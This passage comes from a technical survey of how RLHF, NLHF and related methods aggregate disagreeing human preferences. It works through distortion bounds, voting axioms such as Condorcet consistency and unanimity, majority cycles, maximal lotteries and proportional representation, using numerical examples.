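Another group of results limits the worst case by changing what people vote for. Flanigan, Procaccia and Wang (2023), in *Distortion Under Public-Spirited Voting*, assume that a person ranks responses by a mixture of their own utility and average welfare:

$$v_i(x)=(1-\gamma)\,u_i(x)+\gamma\,W(x)$$

Here γ is the person's level of public spirit. In the 60/40 population, the majority prefers B by 0.1 when it considers only itself, but A's average is 0.34 higher. Once γ exceeds about 0.23, the majority also votes for A, making the vote unanimous.

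If someone with public spirit γ ranks x above y, then v(x) is at least v(y), which is at least γW(y). Adding this up over the share s of people who prefer x gives

$$\frac{W(y)}{W(x)}\ \le\ 1+\frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma\,s}$$

A response that wins half the vote against the best one is therefore worse by a factor of at most 3 when γ = 0.5, and at most 7 when γ = 0.25. This bound requires no assumption about random errors or equal scales. The Copeland winner either beats the best response directly or beats another response that does, so its distortion is at most the square of that factor, which is 9 when γ = 0.5 and 49 when γ = 0.25, for any number of responses. For the Borda rule and plurality, the bound grows linearly with the number of responses, m, and is 101 with 100 responses and γ = 0.5.

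This model again favours different rules from the classical one, and it separates Borda from Copeland, which have the same upper bound under random errors. For RLHF, it would favour fitting rewards to majority labels, which produces the Copeland rule.

Annotators' public spirit depends partly on their instructions. Someone choosing for personal use may have almost none, while a panel deciding what a model should do for everyone might have a lot. Flanigan and colleagues show that Copeland's bound worsens by only a constant factor if up to half of the voters have no public spirit, and that moderate misjudgments of other people's welfare do limited damage. But annotators who have never met the people affected may misjudge their welfare badly. More public spirit can also make a rule do worse. They prove that, among rules that respect unanimous votes, only a dictatorship could always avoid this.

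### Assuming that disagreement is symmetric

Aouad and colleagues restrict the population directly. Their sign estimator relies on symmetry, meaning that for everyone whose utility gap between two responses is above average by some amount, someone else's is below average by the same amount. If the average gap is t, two such people have gaps of t + e and t − e. Their average chance of picking the first response is above one half exactly when t is positive, however large e is. The response with the higher average utility therefore always has the higher win rate, and the unavoidable loss found by Gölz and colleagues disappears.

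Standard RLHF does not fully exploit this, because it fits the reward to the size of every win rate. The sign estimator uses only the order the annotator chose for each pair, and selects the reward that matches the most of these choices. In practice, Aouad and colleagues use a smooth approximation, which a developer could substitute for the usual loss without changing anything else.

The simulation used 200 artificial personas, each based on a real person's answers to about 500 survey questions. GPT-4o-mini estimated how likely each persona was to prefer one answer to another across 43,834 pairs, and utilities fitted to these estimates served as the true preferences. With 200,000 simulated comparisons, the angle between the estimated and true average preferences was 63 degrees under RLHF and 41 under the proposed method (90 would mean they were unrelated). A rival method that sorts annotators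 into types did less well, even though it used data on who made each comparison.

The personas did not have to be symmetric, so the result suggests that the method tolerates some asymmetry. But the disagreement was mild, with two random personas differing by about 10 percentage points on average in how likely they were to prefer a given answer. The main measure, how often the fitted reward ranks a pair wrongly, also counts a misranked near-tie as heavily as a serious mistake, so it doesn't measure how much the improvement raises welfare.

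The sign estimator does not protect a minority that has much more at stake. Aouad and colleagues introduce the problem with a response that 70 percent of users mildly like and the rest strongly dislike. If the response has utility 1 for the first group and −10 for the second, the alternative has utility 0 for everyone, and β is 1, the response wins 51 percent of comparisons although its average utility is −2.3. RLHF and the sign estimator both select it, because with only two responses they follow the majority of comparisons.

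### How likely are RLHF's bad cases?

The exponential loss for RLHF requires a response that appears throughout the comparison data but that the reference policy almost never produces. In the proof, its reference probability is below e^(−297) even at β = 5. Ordinary reuse of old data would not make a whole kind of answer that rare. The size of the loss also depends on annotators choosing very reliably. At β = 10 the earlier example lost a factor of 220, but at β = 5 a similar population (with 2.3 percent of annotators in the minority and a utility of 0.2 for the better response) loses a factor of about 8.5. This part of the case against RLHF seems weak as a prediction about real systems.

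Moderate mismatch is more realistic. The bound for RLHF with clipped rewards grows with B, the logarithmic measure of mismatch, and B can be large for long texts. If two models' probabilities differ by 10 percent for each word, B is about 48 after 500 words. The theorem therefore gives little reassurance about reused data unless developers treat similar texts as one response, though a large bound doesn't mean that large losses occur.

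Losses of order β can also occur under less extreme conditions. In the earlier coin-flip example with β = 5, the minority was set at 19.9 percent of people so that every comparison was tied, but the same mistake happens without a tie. Whenever the minority is between 9.1 and 19.9 percent, its response has the highest average welfare but loses most comparisons.

The typical loss is still small. If the minority's share were equally likely to be anything from 0 to 50 percent, choosing by win rates would pick the wrong response about a fifth of the time and lose about 5 percent of the best achievable welfare overall. In the worst case in the same family, it would lose about 60 percent. The 5 percent figure is a fair summary only if different groups are in the minority on different prompts, because a group that is always a 15 percent minority loses every time.

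### Different guarantees, same choices

Without a distance limit, RLHF and NLHF make the same mistakes throughout that family. Both choose the minority's response when it wins most of its comparisons and reject it when it loses most of them. Yet NLHF's proven guarantee is twice as good as RLHF's. With only two responses, the two methods always favour the same one. They can favour different responses only when there are at least three and the Borda winner loses or ties a head-to-head comparison, or when the distance limit constrains the choice.

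When aggregation rules differ, the one with the better worst-case guarantee can do worse on average. NLHF has a better guarantee than RLHF, but RLHF's Borda ordering does best on average if rankings are error-free and utilities are independent and uniform. Neither assumption describes real annotators well.

A developer can find out how much the choice between the methods matters, without measuring anyone's utility, by applying both to the same comparisons and counting how often they favour different responses. If they rarely do, the difference in their worst cases hardly matters for that data. If they often do, the developer can ask people how much they care about the outcome on the prompts where the methods disagree.

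## Is Condorcet consistency a better test?

Distortion and average-case loss both score an aggregation rule by utilities that nobody observes. Social choice theorists more often check whether a rule satisfies axioms, which are properties that a good rule should have. The usual axioms refer only to people's preferences and the rule's output, so nobody has to assume a common unit of utility, a zero or a value for β.

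In *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024) applied this approach to reward learning. They argue that the usual way of fitting rewards suits annotators who make errors about a shared truth. They think axioms may be a better guide when annotators disagree because their values differ, since there is then no shared truth to estimate.

### The axioms

Four axioms are important for rewards:

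- Unanimity, or Pareto optimality: if everyone prefers x to y, then x gets a higher reward than y.
- Majority consistency: if more than half of the people rank x first, x gets the highest reward.
- Condorcet consistency: if x beats every other response in a head-to-head majority vote, x gets the highest reward.
- Pairwise majority consistency: if the head-to-head majorities together form a ranking, the rewards reproduce that whole ranking.

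Pairwise majority consistency requires nothing when majorities form a cycle, even though it sounds like the strictest of these. As *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026) points out, if three responses form a cycle and a fourth beats all of them, a reward can meet pairwise majority consistency without ranking the fourth response, the Condorcet winner, first.

A policy is Condorcet consistent if it always produces the Condorcet winner, and it satisfies unanimity if it never produces a response to which everyone prefers the same alternative. A trained model can meet these conditions only if training lets it move far enough from its reference policy.

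When every response has its own freely adjustable score, RLHF follows the Borda rule, so it satisfies unanimity but fails the three majority axioms. In the colour example from *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery*, three of the five people rank blue first, but the Borda rule picks red.

Choosing the axioms is also a value judgment. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (2024) describes a version of Arrow's theorem in which unanimity is one of the conditions that no rule for combining rankings can meet together. Unanimity is probably the least controversial of them, so it is surprising that real reward models can violate it.

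### How a reward can reverse a unanimous preference

A real reward model computes all its scores from shared parameters. Ge and colleagues study a simple version, in which the reward is a weighted sum of a response's features and training adjusts only the weights. They prove that such a reward, when fitted with the standard loss or almost any other convex loss, can rank one response below another even when everyone prefers the first.

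The following example adapts their construction. Responses differ in length and accuracy, both measured relative to a short answer c. Ninety percent of annotators value length and accuracy equally, while the other 10 percent care only about brevity. Each annotator compares every pair of responses without error.

| | Length | Accuracy | Utility for the 90% | Utility for the 10% | Fitted reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
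| a | 2 | 1 | 3 | −2 | 3.0 |
| b | 1 | 1 | 2 | −1 | 1.7 |
| c | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| d | −0.01 | 0.015 | 0.005 | 0.01 | −0.006 |

Everyone prefers d to c, but d gets the lower reward. The model has only two weights to fit six comparisons. In the five comparisons that people disagree about, the longer response gets 90 percent of the votes, and the best fit gives length a weight of about 1.3 and accuracy a weight of about 0.5. With these weights, being slightly shorter than c lowers d's reward more than being more accurate raises it. Different weights could rank d above c, but because the two responses are so similar, this would barely reduce the loss on that pair, and it would worsen the fit on the other five.

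Hollender and Kraiczy (2026) compare this to a limited budget in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*. When annotators disagree about a pair, a large reward gap in either direction incurs a high loss because it contradicts somebody's vote. This limits how far apart the model can score responses, and most of the separation goes to comparisons that are common or involve large differences in features.

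The reversal in the example would hardly affect a trained model. With λ = 0.1, a reward gap of 0.006 changes the relative odds of c and d by about 6 percent, and everyone is nearly indifferent between the two. The proof by Ge and colleagues also relies on near-copies. It shows that unanimity can fail, but not that RLHF often reverses a strong preference that everybody shares. Even a tiny reversal violates an axiom, but this one would barely affect distortion.

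Perfect agreement is rare among hundreds of annotators. Hollender and Kraiczy think unanimity matters more when a few written principles guide the comparisons, as in Anthropic's Constitutional AI. Each principle then counts as a voter, and if unanimity fails, a response that is both less helpful and more toxic than another could get the higher reward.

More flexible reward models can also violate unanimity. Hollender and Kraiczy prove this for polynomials of any fixed degree, and for neural networks with suitably limited parameters and one hidden layer of any fixed width of at least two. Their proof for polynomials uses two groups that disagree about every pair except one. It places the responses so that a single polynomial fits the disputed pairs best, and that polynomial reverses the pair on which the groups agree. For degree k this takes k(k + 1) + 2 responses, or 8 for degree 2 and 112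 for degree 10. Flexible models are therefore harder to break in this way, but a language model can produce far more than 112 responses. Hollender and Kraiczy conjecture that the result extends to transformers, the networks behind language models.

### Repairs

Ge and colleagues prove that fitting the reward to majority labels restores pairwise majority consistency, provided the reward class can express the majority ranking. But this doesn't restore unanimity, because the rule uses only the winner of each pair and so treats a majority of 51 percent the same as one of 100 percent. If a linear reward can't reproduce all the majority preferences, the rule has to reverse at least one of them, and it may reverse one that every annotator shares.

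Ge and colleagues therefore propose a different procedure. It considers only rankings that a linear reward can produce and that respect every unanimous preference. Among these, it gives first place to the response that wins the most head-to-head votes, then fills second place the same way, and so on. The result satisfies unanimity, majority consistency and pairwise majority consistency, and a developer can compute it by solving a series of small linear programs. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* also uses linear programming, and any reward that meets the constraints of its second program satisfies all four axioms.

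Developers could also keep ordinary training and change the data. Hollender and Kraiczy represent each comparison as an arrow from one response's features to the other's. If the arrows all have the same length and point equally often in every direction, a linear reward fitted to the data respects every unanimous preference, including those about responses that nobody has compared. Rescaling the arrows is easy, but covering every direction may require reweighting the data or collecting more of it. Even under these conditions, the reward can still fail pairwise majority consistency.

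### When RLHF passes the majority tests

Xiao, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF*, ask why RLHF works well in practice if it fails so many axioms. They answer that developers usually ask at most one annotator about each pair, so the win rate for a pair is either 0 or 1. They prove that RLHF satisfies both Condorcet consistency and pairwise majority consistency under this condition.

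For example, if annotators compare every pair exactly once, a response's average win rate is the share of rivals it beats. The Borda and Copeland rules then give the same ranking, and the Copeland rule satisfies both axioms.

But the "majority" for each pair is now a single person. Suppose 60 percent of the population prefers x to each of nine rivals, and a different random annotator judges each pair. The chance that x wins all nine comparisons is 0.6⁹, or about 1 percent. So x is the Condorcet winner in the population but almost never in the data, and RLHF may well pick another response. Each response's expected number of wins is also proportional to its Borda score in the population, so with many responses the ranking tends towards the population's Borda ranking, which the axioms were supposed to rule out. The theorem shows that RLHF is consistent with its labels, which is a much weaker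 property than consistency with the majority of the people those labels are meant to represent.

### A majority cycle, and what a maximal lottery does with it

Sometimes no ranking can satisfy every majority. Suppose 100 annotators rank three responses as follows.

| Annotators | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | A | B | C |
| 35 | B | C | A |
| 25 | C | A | B |

A beats B by 65 votes to 35, B beats C by 75 to 25, and C beats A by 60 to 40. Each annotator has a consistent ranking, but the majorities form a cycle. Whichever response a developer chooses, at least 60 of the 100 annotators would prefer a particular alternative.

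The Borda rule picks B, which wins 110 of its 200 votes, compared with 105 for A and 85 for C. A maximal lottery randomises instead. In a three-way cycle, each response's probability is proportional to the winning margin between the other two. The margins are 50 votes for B over C, 20 for C over A and 30 for A over B, so the lottery is

$$\Pr(A)=0.5,\qquad \Pr(B)=0.2,\qquad \Pr(C)=0.3$$

No response beats this lottery on average. Against B, for example, the lottery gains an average of 0.5 × 30 = 15 votes from producing A and loses an average of 0.3 × 50 = 15 from producing C, so the two tie on average.

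The main result about NLHF in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (Liu, Long and colleagues, 2025) is that, without ties or a penalty for leaving the reference policy, it mixes responses exactly when there is no Condorcet winner. A cycle alone isn't enough, because if a fourth response beat A, B and C by a single vote each, NLHF would always produce it. Liu and colleagues present mixing as a way to preserve minority preferences, but the probabilities don't follow the sizes of the groups. B is the first choice of 35 people and C of only 25, yet NLHF produces B 20 percent of the time and C 30 percent.

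Maximal lotteries satisfy both Condorcet consistency and unanimity, and they never choose a Condorcet loser. Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond RLHF and NLHF*, note that maximal lotteries fail monotonicity, which requires that a response not lose probability when people rank it higher. In the example, suppose five of the 25 people in the last group move A from second place to third. A's margin over B falls from 30 votes to 20, but A's probability rises to 56 percent. C, which those five people still rank first, drops from 30 percent to 22. The lottery used A's strength against B to offset C's weakness against B, so when A gets weaker against B, the lottery has to contain less C. The Borda rule satisfies monotonicity.

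### How common are cycles?

Liu and colleagues estimate that, with three responses, about 6 percent of the possible ways to divide a population among the six rankings produce a cycle. They also prove that, with three or more annotators, the chance of at least one cycle approaches 1 exponentially fast as the number of responses, n, grows. The chance that a Condorcet winner exists falls toward zero, roughly as 1/√n for three annotators and almost as fast as 1/n for a large odd number of them.

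The proof assumes that each annotator independently draws a ranking from the same distribution. In the simplest case, every ranking is equally likely. In the more general case, called the Luce model, each response has a positive weight. An annotator picks the first-place response with probability proportional to its weight, then picks second place from the remaining responses in the same way, and so on. The weights must stay between two fixed positive limits as the number of responses grows.

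Cycles therefore become nearly certain as the number of responses grows, but not as the number of annotators grows. Suppose one strong response has a weight of 10 and 100 others each have a weight of 1. Each annotator prefers the strong response to any given rival with probability 10/11. With three annotators, a given rival wins the majority vote about 2.3 percent of the time, so on average two or three of the 100 will beat the strong response by chance. With 1,001 annotators, practically none will. If all the weights differ and the list of responses is fixed, adding annotators eventually removes every cycle, because the majority preferences come to match the order of the weights.

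So the theorem mostly describes small panels judging many responses. It doesn't show how often cycles arise from lasting disagreements between groups, like the one in the table, because its model has no such groups. A single cycle among poor responses also counts, although it makes no difference to a language model that never produces them. The lack of a Condorcet winner is a bigger problem for Condorcet consistency, which then requires nothing of a rule.

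### What a single reward leaves out

*The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (Dong, Yu and Poupart, 2026) connects cycles to the features that a reward model uses. Suppose three responses form a cycle in which each beats the next one in two-thirds of comparisons. The Bradley–Terry model needs a reward gap of log 2 to reproduce each win rate. But the gaps around a cycle must add up to zero, and these would add up to 3 log 2.

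Dong and colleagues split the reward model's excess loss, meaning its loss above that of predicting win rates perfectly, into two parts. The embedding loss comes from features too coarse to tell some responses apart. The agreement cost comes from win rates that no single reward can reproduce. Finer features reduce the embedding loss but can reveal cycles that coarser features had averaged away, so they conclude that the richest representation may not be the best. In experiments with ratings of jokes, rankings of sushi and judgments of chatbot dialogues, the total excess loss was often lowest at an intermediate number of features.

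The split is useful, but finer features can't raise the lowest achievable total, because a model can still compute any reward it could compute from coarser ones. In the two-thirds cycle, that total stays at about 0.057 per comparison whether the features merge all three responses or separate them all. Separating them only turns embedding loss into agreement cost. If an intermediate number of features works best, the cause must therefore be something else, such as imperfect fitting or restrictions on the reward. The part of the tradeoff that remains is a limit on any single reward, which NLHF avoids by using the win rates directly.

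### Majority winners and average welfare

Passing the Condorcet test doesn't guarantee high average welfare. In the 60/40 population without errors, B is the Condorcet winner, but its average welfare is 0.30, compared with 0.64 for A. RLHF, on the other hand, isn't Condorcet consistent, but Oko and colleagues found that its distortion is close to the best possible when the comparison data match the reference policy.

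Maximal lotteries do well on both tests. They select the Condorcet winner when there is one, and NLHF, which applies the same idea, has the best distortion guarantee possible with one anonymous comparison per annotator. Part of the reason is that NLHF follows the majority of comparisons, which can differ from the majority of annotators when people make errors. Comparisons give less weight to annotators who are nearly indifferent. In the 60/40 population at β = 5, 60 percent of annotators prefer B, but A wins 62 percent of the comparisons, so NLHF chooses A.

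Someone who believes each person should count once ought to object to this. They could ask every annotator about the same pair several times, record each person's usual answer and count those answers. B would then win, which would lose more than half of the achievable welfare. Maximal lotteries satisfy both standards partly because noisy data blur the difference between them.

The standards also diverge when each annotator supplies two or more comparisons. As in the variant of the coin-flip example, a minority's favourite can then be a Condorcet loser and still have the highest average welfare. Data on who made each comparison could reveal this, but a rule that avoids Condorcet losers can't act on it, so the general lower bound on distortion still applies. Avoiding Condorcet losers therefore means giving up some of the welfare that richer data could provide.

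### The case for majority rule, and the case against

The best argument for majority rule is that it doesn't require comparing the sizes of different people's gains. Critics who say B is the wrong choice in the 60/40 population have to claim that each member of the minority gains more than 1.5 times as much from A as each member of the majority gains from B, and error-free votes contain no evidence for that. A developer can also justify a Condorcet winner to anyone who complains, because more people would object to switching to any given alternative than would welcome it.

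However, intensity matters even without comparisons between people. Suppose there are three prompts and three groups of equal size, and each group is in the minority on one prompt. On every prompt, the two majority groups each gain 0.1 from their preferred response, and the minority group gains 1 from the other. If annotators make no errors, majority rule always picks the majority's response, and everyone ends up with a total of 0 + 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.2. If the model always gave the minority's response, everyone would get 1. All three groups prefer the second policy, and each person can tell this from their own utilities alone. Majority rule applied prompt by prompt can therefore violate unanimity over whole policies.

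This argument depends on groups taking turns in the minority. If the same people are outnumbered on every prompt, they lose every time, however small the majority. Kim and colleagues point out that when two groups are almost equal in size, RLHF and NLHF both produce only what the slightly larger one prefers, unless something like a distance limit constrains the policy. A tiny shift in the data can then completely reverse the model's behaviour. For the same reason, Hollender and Kraiczy doubt that pairwise majority consistency is desirable, since many developers would prefer a gradual change to a sudden jump at 50 percent.

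Replacing majority rule with average welfare would help a permanent minority only if its members had more at stake than the majority's. If everyone had equal stakes, a group of 49 percent would still lose on every prompt.

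## Is proportionality a better test?

Proportionality requires a group's influence on the outcome to match its share of the population. A permanent minority of 49 percent would then shape about half of what a model produces, instead of losing on every prompt. Many countries elect their parliaments this way, so a party with 40 percent of the vote gets about 40 percent of the seats.

### From committees to single answers

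Voting theorists usually define proportionality for committees. Suppose 100 people elect a committee of ten, and each person approves as many candidates as they like. A group of ten is then large enough to deserve one seat. If ten or more people all approve the same candidate, the justified representation axiom requires the committee to include someone whom at least one of them approves. Stronger versions entitle larger groups to more seats, so 40 people who agree deserve four.

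A language model that gives one answer to a prompt has only one seat to fill. Only the whole population is large enough to claim it, so the axiom protects no minority. Researchers have adapted proportionality to models in several ways:

- The policy can randomise, so that a response favoured by 40 percent of people appears about 40 percent of the time.
- The developer can train several reward models whose disagreements match those of the annotators.
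- The model can offer a slate of answers, which works like a committee.

### What a proportional mix costs

Suppose 60 percent of users get a utility of 1 from response A and 0 from B, and the other 40 percent get the reverse.

| Policy | Utility for the 60% | Utility for the 40% | Average welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always A | 1 | 0 | 0.60 |
| A 60% of the time, B 40% of the time | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.52 |

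Always answering A gives the highest average, about 1.15 times the mix's. With the mix, the minority gets the response it wants in 40 percent of conversations instead of never. Each member of the minority gains 0.4 and each member of the majority loses 0.4, so the average drops only because the majority is larger.

With two groups like these, the loss factor never exceeds about 1.21, but it can be much larger with many groups. If m groups each value a different single response, the factor can reach (√m + 1)/2, which is 5.5 for 100 groups. It reaches 5.5 when one group contains 10 percent of people and the other 99 contain about 0.9 percent each. Under a proportional mix, less than 2 percent of the responses these people get are, on average, ones they value.

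When stakes are unequal, a mix can also raise average welfare. In the original 60/40 population, producing B 60 percent of the time and A 40 percent raises the average from 0.30 under majority rule to 0.44. In the second population, where the votes are the same but B is better, the mix lowers the average from 0.76 to 0.54. The better output's average is 2.13 times majority rule's in the first population and equal to it in the second. For the mix, the ratios are about 1.47 and 1.42. A developer who can't tell which group has more at stake could therefore use a proportional mix to limit the worst-case loss, even if average welfare is the only goal.

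### Inferring group sizes from pairwise data

Random dictatorship draws an annotator at random and outputs their top choice, so each response's probability equals the share of people who rank it first. Kim and colleagues turn this idea into two axioms. Population-proportional alignment requires the policy to give each response a probability of at least α times the share of people who rank it first, so α = 1 means exact proportionality. Population-bounded manipulability limits what a group can gain by misreporting its preferences. A group that makes up a share w of the population cannot raise its favourite's probability above γ₁w + γ₂, where γ₁ > 0 and γ₁ + γ₂ = 1.

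Without a distance limit, RLHF and NLHF fail both axioms for every choice of the constants. Random dictatorship satisfies both perfectly, but pairwise comparisons don't contain enough information to carry it out. If half of the annotators rank three responses A, B, C and the other half rank them C, B, A, every pairwise win rate is 50%, just as it is when all six rankings are equally common. But B is nobody's top choice in the first population, while a third of annotators prefer it to both alternatives in the second. Kim and colleagues prove that with M responses, no method based on pairwise win rates can guarantee an α above 2/M.

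They can still set an upper limit on each group's size. Everyone who ranks a response first also prefers it to each of its rivals, so its share of first choices can't exceed its lowest win rate:

$$u_i=\min_{j\neq i}\ p(y_i\succ y_j)$$

Their algorithm produces each response in proportion to this limit:

$$\pi(y_i)=\frac{u_i}{\sum_j u_j}$$

In the majority cycle from the previous section, A's lowest win rate is 40 percent, B's is 35 and C's is 25. These add up to 100 percent, so the algorithm recovers the groups exactly:

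| Response | Share of first choices | Probability under NLHF | Probability under the proportional rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40% | 50% | 40% |
| B | 35% | 20% | 35% |
| C | 25% | 30% | 25% |

It does less well in the population split between A, B, C and C, B, A. Each response's lowest win rate is 50 percent, so each gets a third. A and C therefore get two-thirds of their fair share, and B gets a third although nobody ranks it first. In general, every response is guaranteed at least 1/Σu of its fair share, and a developer can calculate this bound from the win rates alone.

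No rule can satisfy both proportional alignment and Condorcet consistency, since a Condorcet winner would take all the probability and leave none for other people's favourites. The two approaches are otherwise closely related. *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice* (2015) shows that only maximal lotteries satisfy population consistency (if two groups would each choose the same lottery, they also choose it together), cloning consistency (copies of one response don't change the probabilities of the others) and Condorcet consistency. Random dictatorship satisfies the first two axioms but not Condorcet consistency.

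Kim and colleagues propose a compromise that multiplies each u by e^{ηu} before rescaling. At η = 0 this is the proportional rule, and as η grows the policy concentrates on the response with the highest u, which is the Condorcet winner if there is one.

They tested the method on 1,297 people's rankings of 20 films. The win rate below is how often people prefer the policy's film to one picked uniformly at random.

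| Method | Win rate | α achieved |
|---|---|---|
| RLHF | 77.8% | 0 |
| NLHF | 77.1% | 0 |
| Proportional rule (η = 0) | 59.9% | 0.49 |
| Proportional rule with very large η | 77.8% | 0 |

Under the proportional rule, even the most under-represented film appeared about half as often as its share of first choices would warrant. The rule lowered the win rate by 18 points, although a lower win rate doesn't necessarily mean lower average welfare.

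The results for language models are weaker. Kim and colleagues fine-tuned a small model, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, on questions about favourite colours with 1,000 simulated annotators. The proportional rule reached an α of only 0.09 and a win rate of 62 percent against the original model, compared with zero and 86 percent for DPO. On general prompts, with GPT-4.1 supplying the comparisons, α rose from 0.38 to 0.50 for groups that preferred different styles, with almost no drop in win rate. For groups that differed in expertise, it rose only from 0.13 to 0.14.

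### Several rewards instead of one

Another approach is to preserve the disagreement when fitting rewards. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues, 2025) trains a small weighted set of reward models. The set is pairwise calibrated if, for every pair of responses, the total weight of the models that score one response higher equals the share of annotators who prefer it. If 60 percent of annotators prefer A to B, the models that score A higher should have a combined weight of 0.6. The developer needs several annotators per pair, but no record of who they were.

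A few rewards are enough for approximate calibration, for the same reason that an opinion poll can be small. If 25 randomly drawn annotators each had their own reward, the squared gap between the rewards' split and the population's would average at most 0.01 on any pair. But developers don't know anyone's full preferences, and finding a perfectly calibrated set from vote shares is NP-hard. Halpern and colleagues instead train one reward at a time, fitting each to the errors left by the previous ones.

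On four datasets, two to four such rewards matched the annotators' splits better than any single reward could. However, this comparison treats a single reward as predicting a unanimous vote on every pair, which makes it easy to beat. Two opposite rewards with equal weights, chosen without learning anything from annotators, would predict a 50–50 split on every pair. They would beat any single reward whenever the average majority is below 75 percent, as it is in two of the four datasets.

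The paper also proves that a developer can remove extreme rewards without losing much calibration. But a reward counts as extreme only if it disagrees with annotators more than twice as often as the best single reward does. In the dataset with the most disagreement, the average majority is 63 percent, so even the best reward disagrees with annotators at least 37 percent of the time. A reward that always sided with the minority would disagree 63 percent of the time, which is less than twice as often, so it would not count as extreme and the theorem gives no protection against it in this dataset.

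Pairwise calibration also doesn't determine how often each response should appear. In the population split between the rankings A, B, C and C, B, A, a set with those two rankings is perfectly calibrated, and so is a set with all six possible rankings. If the developer trains a policy on each reward and picks one at random for each request, B never appears with the first set and appears a third of the time with the second.

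Xiao and colleagues define proportionality for the policy. Their axiom, group preference matching, gives each group its own target distribution over responses and requires the policy to be the average of these, weighted by group size. With two responses, RLHF can meet this requirement. As in the earlier example, a 60–40 vote leads to a 60–40 policy if λ is 1 and the reference policy produces both responses equally often. With the same settings, RLHF fails in the three-response example above. All three rewards are equal, so it produces B a third of the time even though neither group ranks it first. Xiao and colleagues prove that the target distribution exists and is unique but don't provide an algorithm for reaching it, as Kim and colleagues note.

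### A slate of answers

Developers can apply the committee axioms to a slate almost unchanged. *Social Choice Foundations for Simulation-Augmented Generation* (Kraiczy, Milli and colleagues, 2026) studies a system that simulates members of a population when a user asks a contentious question, then combines their answers into one response. Querying thousands of simulated people would be too slow, so the system has to choose perhaps ten who represent the rest.

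One of their procedures works like a market. With 100 people and ten places, everyone starts with a budget of 1 and a place costs 10. The procedure first counts only very high rewards as support for an answer, then gradually lowers the threshold. An answer gets a place as soon as its supporters can jointly pay the 10. In the all-or-nothing example, the 60 people can buy six places and the 40 can buy four.

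The resulting slate satisfies a version of justified representation based on rewards. Suppose some answer not on the slate would give 40 of the 100 people a reward of at least t each. Then at least four answers on the slate must each give a reward of at least t to someone in that group. This guarantee is limited, because all four answers could please the same person. The definition also assumes that t means the same for everyone, which raises the earlier problem of comparing utilities.

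Kraiczy and colleagues prove that the number of simulated people needed grows only with the logarithm of the population's size. On political questions and personal advice, their method satisfied the axiom more often than random selection or standard clustering did, but they measured this against the simulated people. They also did not settle how to combine the chosen answers, so a proportional set of answers could still lead to a one-sided final response.

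### Keeping the worst case and replacing the average

Proportionality doesn't require giving up worst-case analysis. Ebadian, Kahng and colleagues (2022), in *Optimized Distortion and Proportional Fairness in Voting*, keep the worst-case ratio but replace average welfare with a measure called proportional fairness:

$$\mathrm{PF}(\pi)=\max_{y}\ \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{u_i(y)}{u_i(\pi)}$$

Here u_i(π) is person i's expected utility under the policy. For each response y, the formula averages, across people, the factor by which each person's utility would change if the model always produced y. A score of 1 is perfect, and the policy that maximises Nash welfare always achieves it.

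In the all-or-nothing example, the 60–40 mix scores 1. Always answering A scores infinity, because the minority gets nothing and a switch to B would improve its utility by an unlimited factor. Average welfare ranks these two policies in the opposite order. But in the original 60/40 population, always answering A scores 1, because the majority loses only a fifth of its utility when it gets A instead of B. So proportional fairness takes the strength of preferences into account, but it compares each person's utility only with that same person's utility under other policies. Like Nash welfare, it needs a zero point for each person's utility but no common unit across people.

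A policy with a score of α also gives every group a guarantee based on its size. For example, suppose 40 percent of people could choose the model's response 40 percent of the time and got no utility from it the rest of the time. At least one of them would then get at most α times their current utility. Economists call this guarantee the core.

The distortion of proportional fairness is the worst score over all utilities that fit people's rankings. For a given person and response y, the worst case is that the person values y and everything they rank above it equally, and values nothing else. The person then contributes to the average 1 divided by the probability that the policy produces y or something they rank higher.

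With a 60–40 vote for B over A, the best policy on this measure produces B about 55 percent of the time, and its score is never worse than 1.49. Random dictatorship's score can be as bad as 1.6, and majority rule's can be arbitrarily bad.

For m responses, Ebadian and colleagues prove that some rule always achieves a score of at most 2(1 + ln 2m), and that no rule can do better than order log m. In the proof, they treat the problem as a game between a policy and an opponent who chooses a response y to make the score as bad as possible.

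1. The minimax theorem, a basic result about such games, allows us to assume that the opponent first commits to a distribution over responses and the policy then reacts to it.
2. The policy can copy the opponent's distribution half of the time and pick a response uniformly at random otherwise.
3. Take one person and let T_j be the policy's probability of producing one of that person's top j responses. The person's expected contribution is at most twice the sum of (T_j − T_{j−1})/T_j. After the first term, which is 1, each term is at most ln T_j − ln T_{j−1}.
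4. T₁ is at least 1/(2m) and the last T is 1, so the sum is at most 1 + ln 2m.

The same paper contains the rule mentioned earlier that achieves the optimal order of √m for average welfare. The proven guarantees compare as follows:

| Number of responses | Proportional fairness | Average welfare |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 8.0 | 6.3 |
| 100 | 12.6 | 20.0 |
| 1,000 | 17.2 | 63.2 |

The two ratios measure different losses, but the guarantee for proportional fairness grows much more slowly than the one for average welfare. It also holds for any non-negative utilities, while the guarantee for average welfare requires normalised ones. Both guarantees assume complete rankings without errors.

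The rule for average welfare also relies on proportional representation. Half of the time it picks uniformly from all m responses, and otherwise it picks one from a representative committee of about √m responses. Ebadian and colleagues explain that ignoring a large group's favourites is risky even for someone who cares only about average welfare, because that group may be the one with strong preferences.

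### Who counts as a group?

Kim and colleagues define a group as the people who share a first choice, which works badly when a model words the same answer in many ways. Suppose A beats B by 60 to 40, and the data contain 30 near-identical versions of A. Annotators choose between any two copies about evenly, so each copy's lowest win rate is 50 percent, while B's is 40 percent. The proportional rule then produces B less than 3 percent of the time, down from 40 percent with only one version of A. To prevent this, a developer would first have to merge the copies, which requires deciding which differences between answers matter.

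Proportional fairness avoids this difficulty because it covers every possible group. Pairwise calibration doesn't require defined groups either, but it doesn't specify what the final policy should produce.

### When a lottery passes over a good compromise

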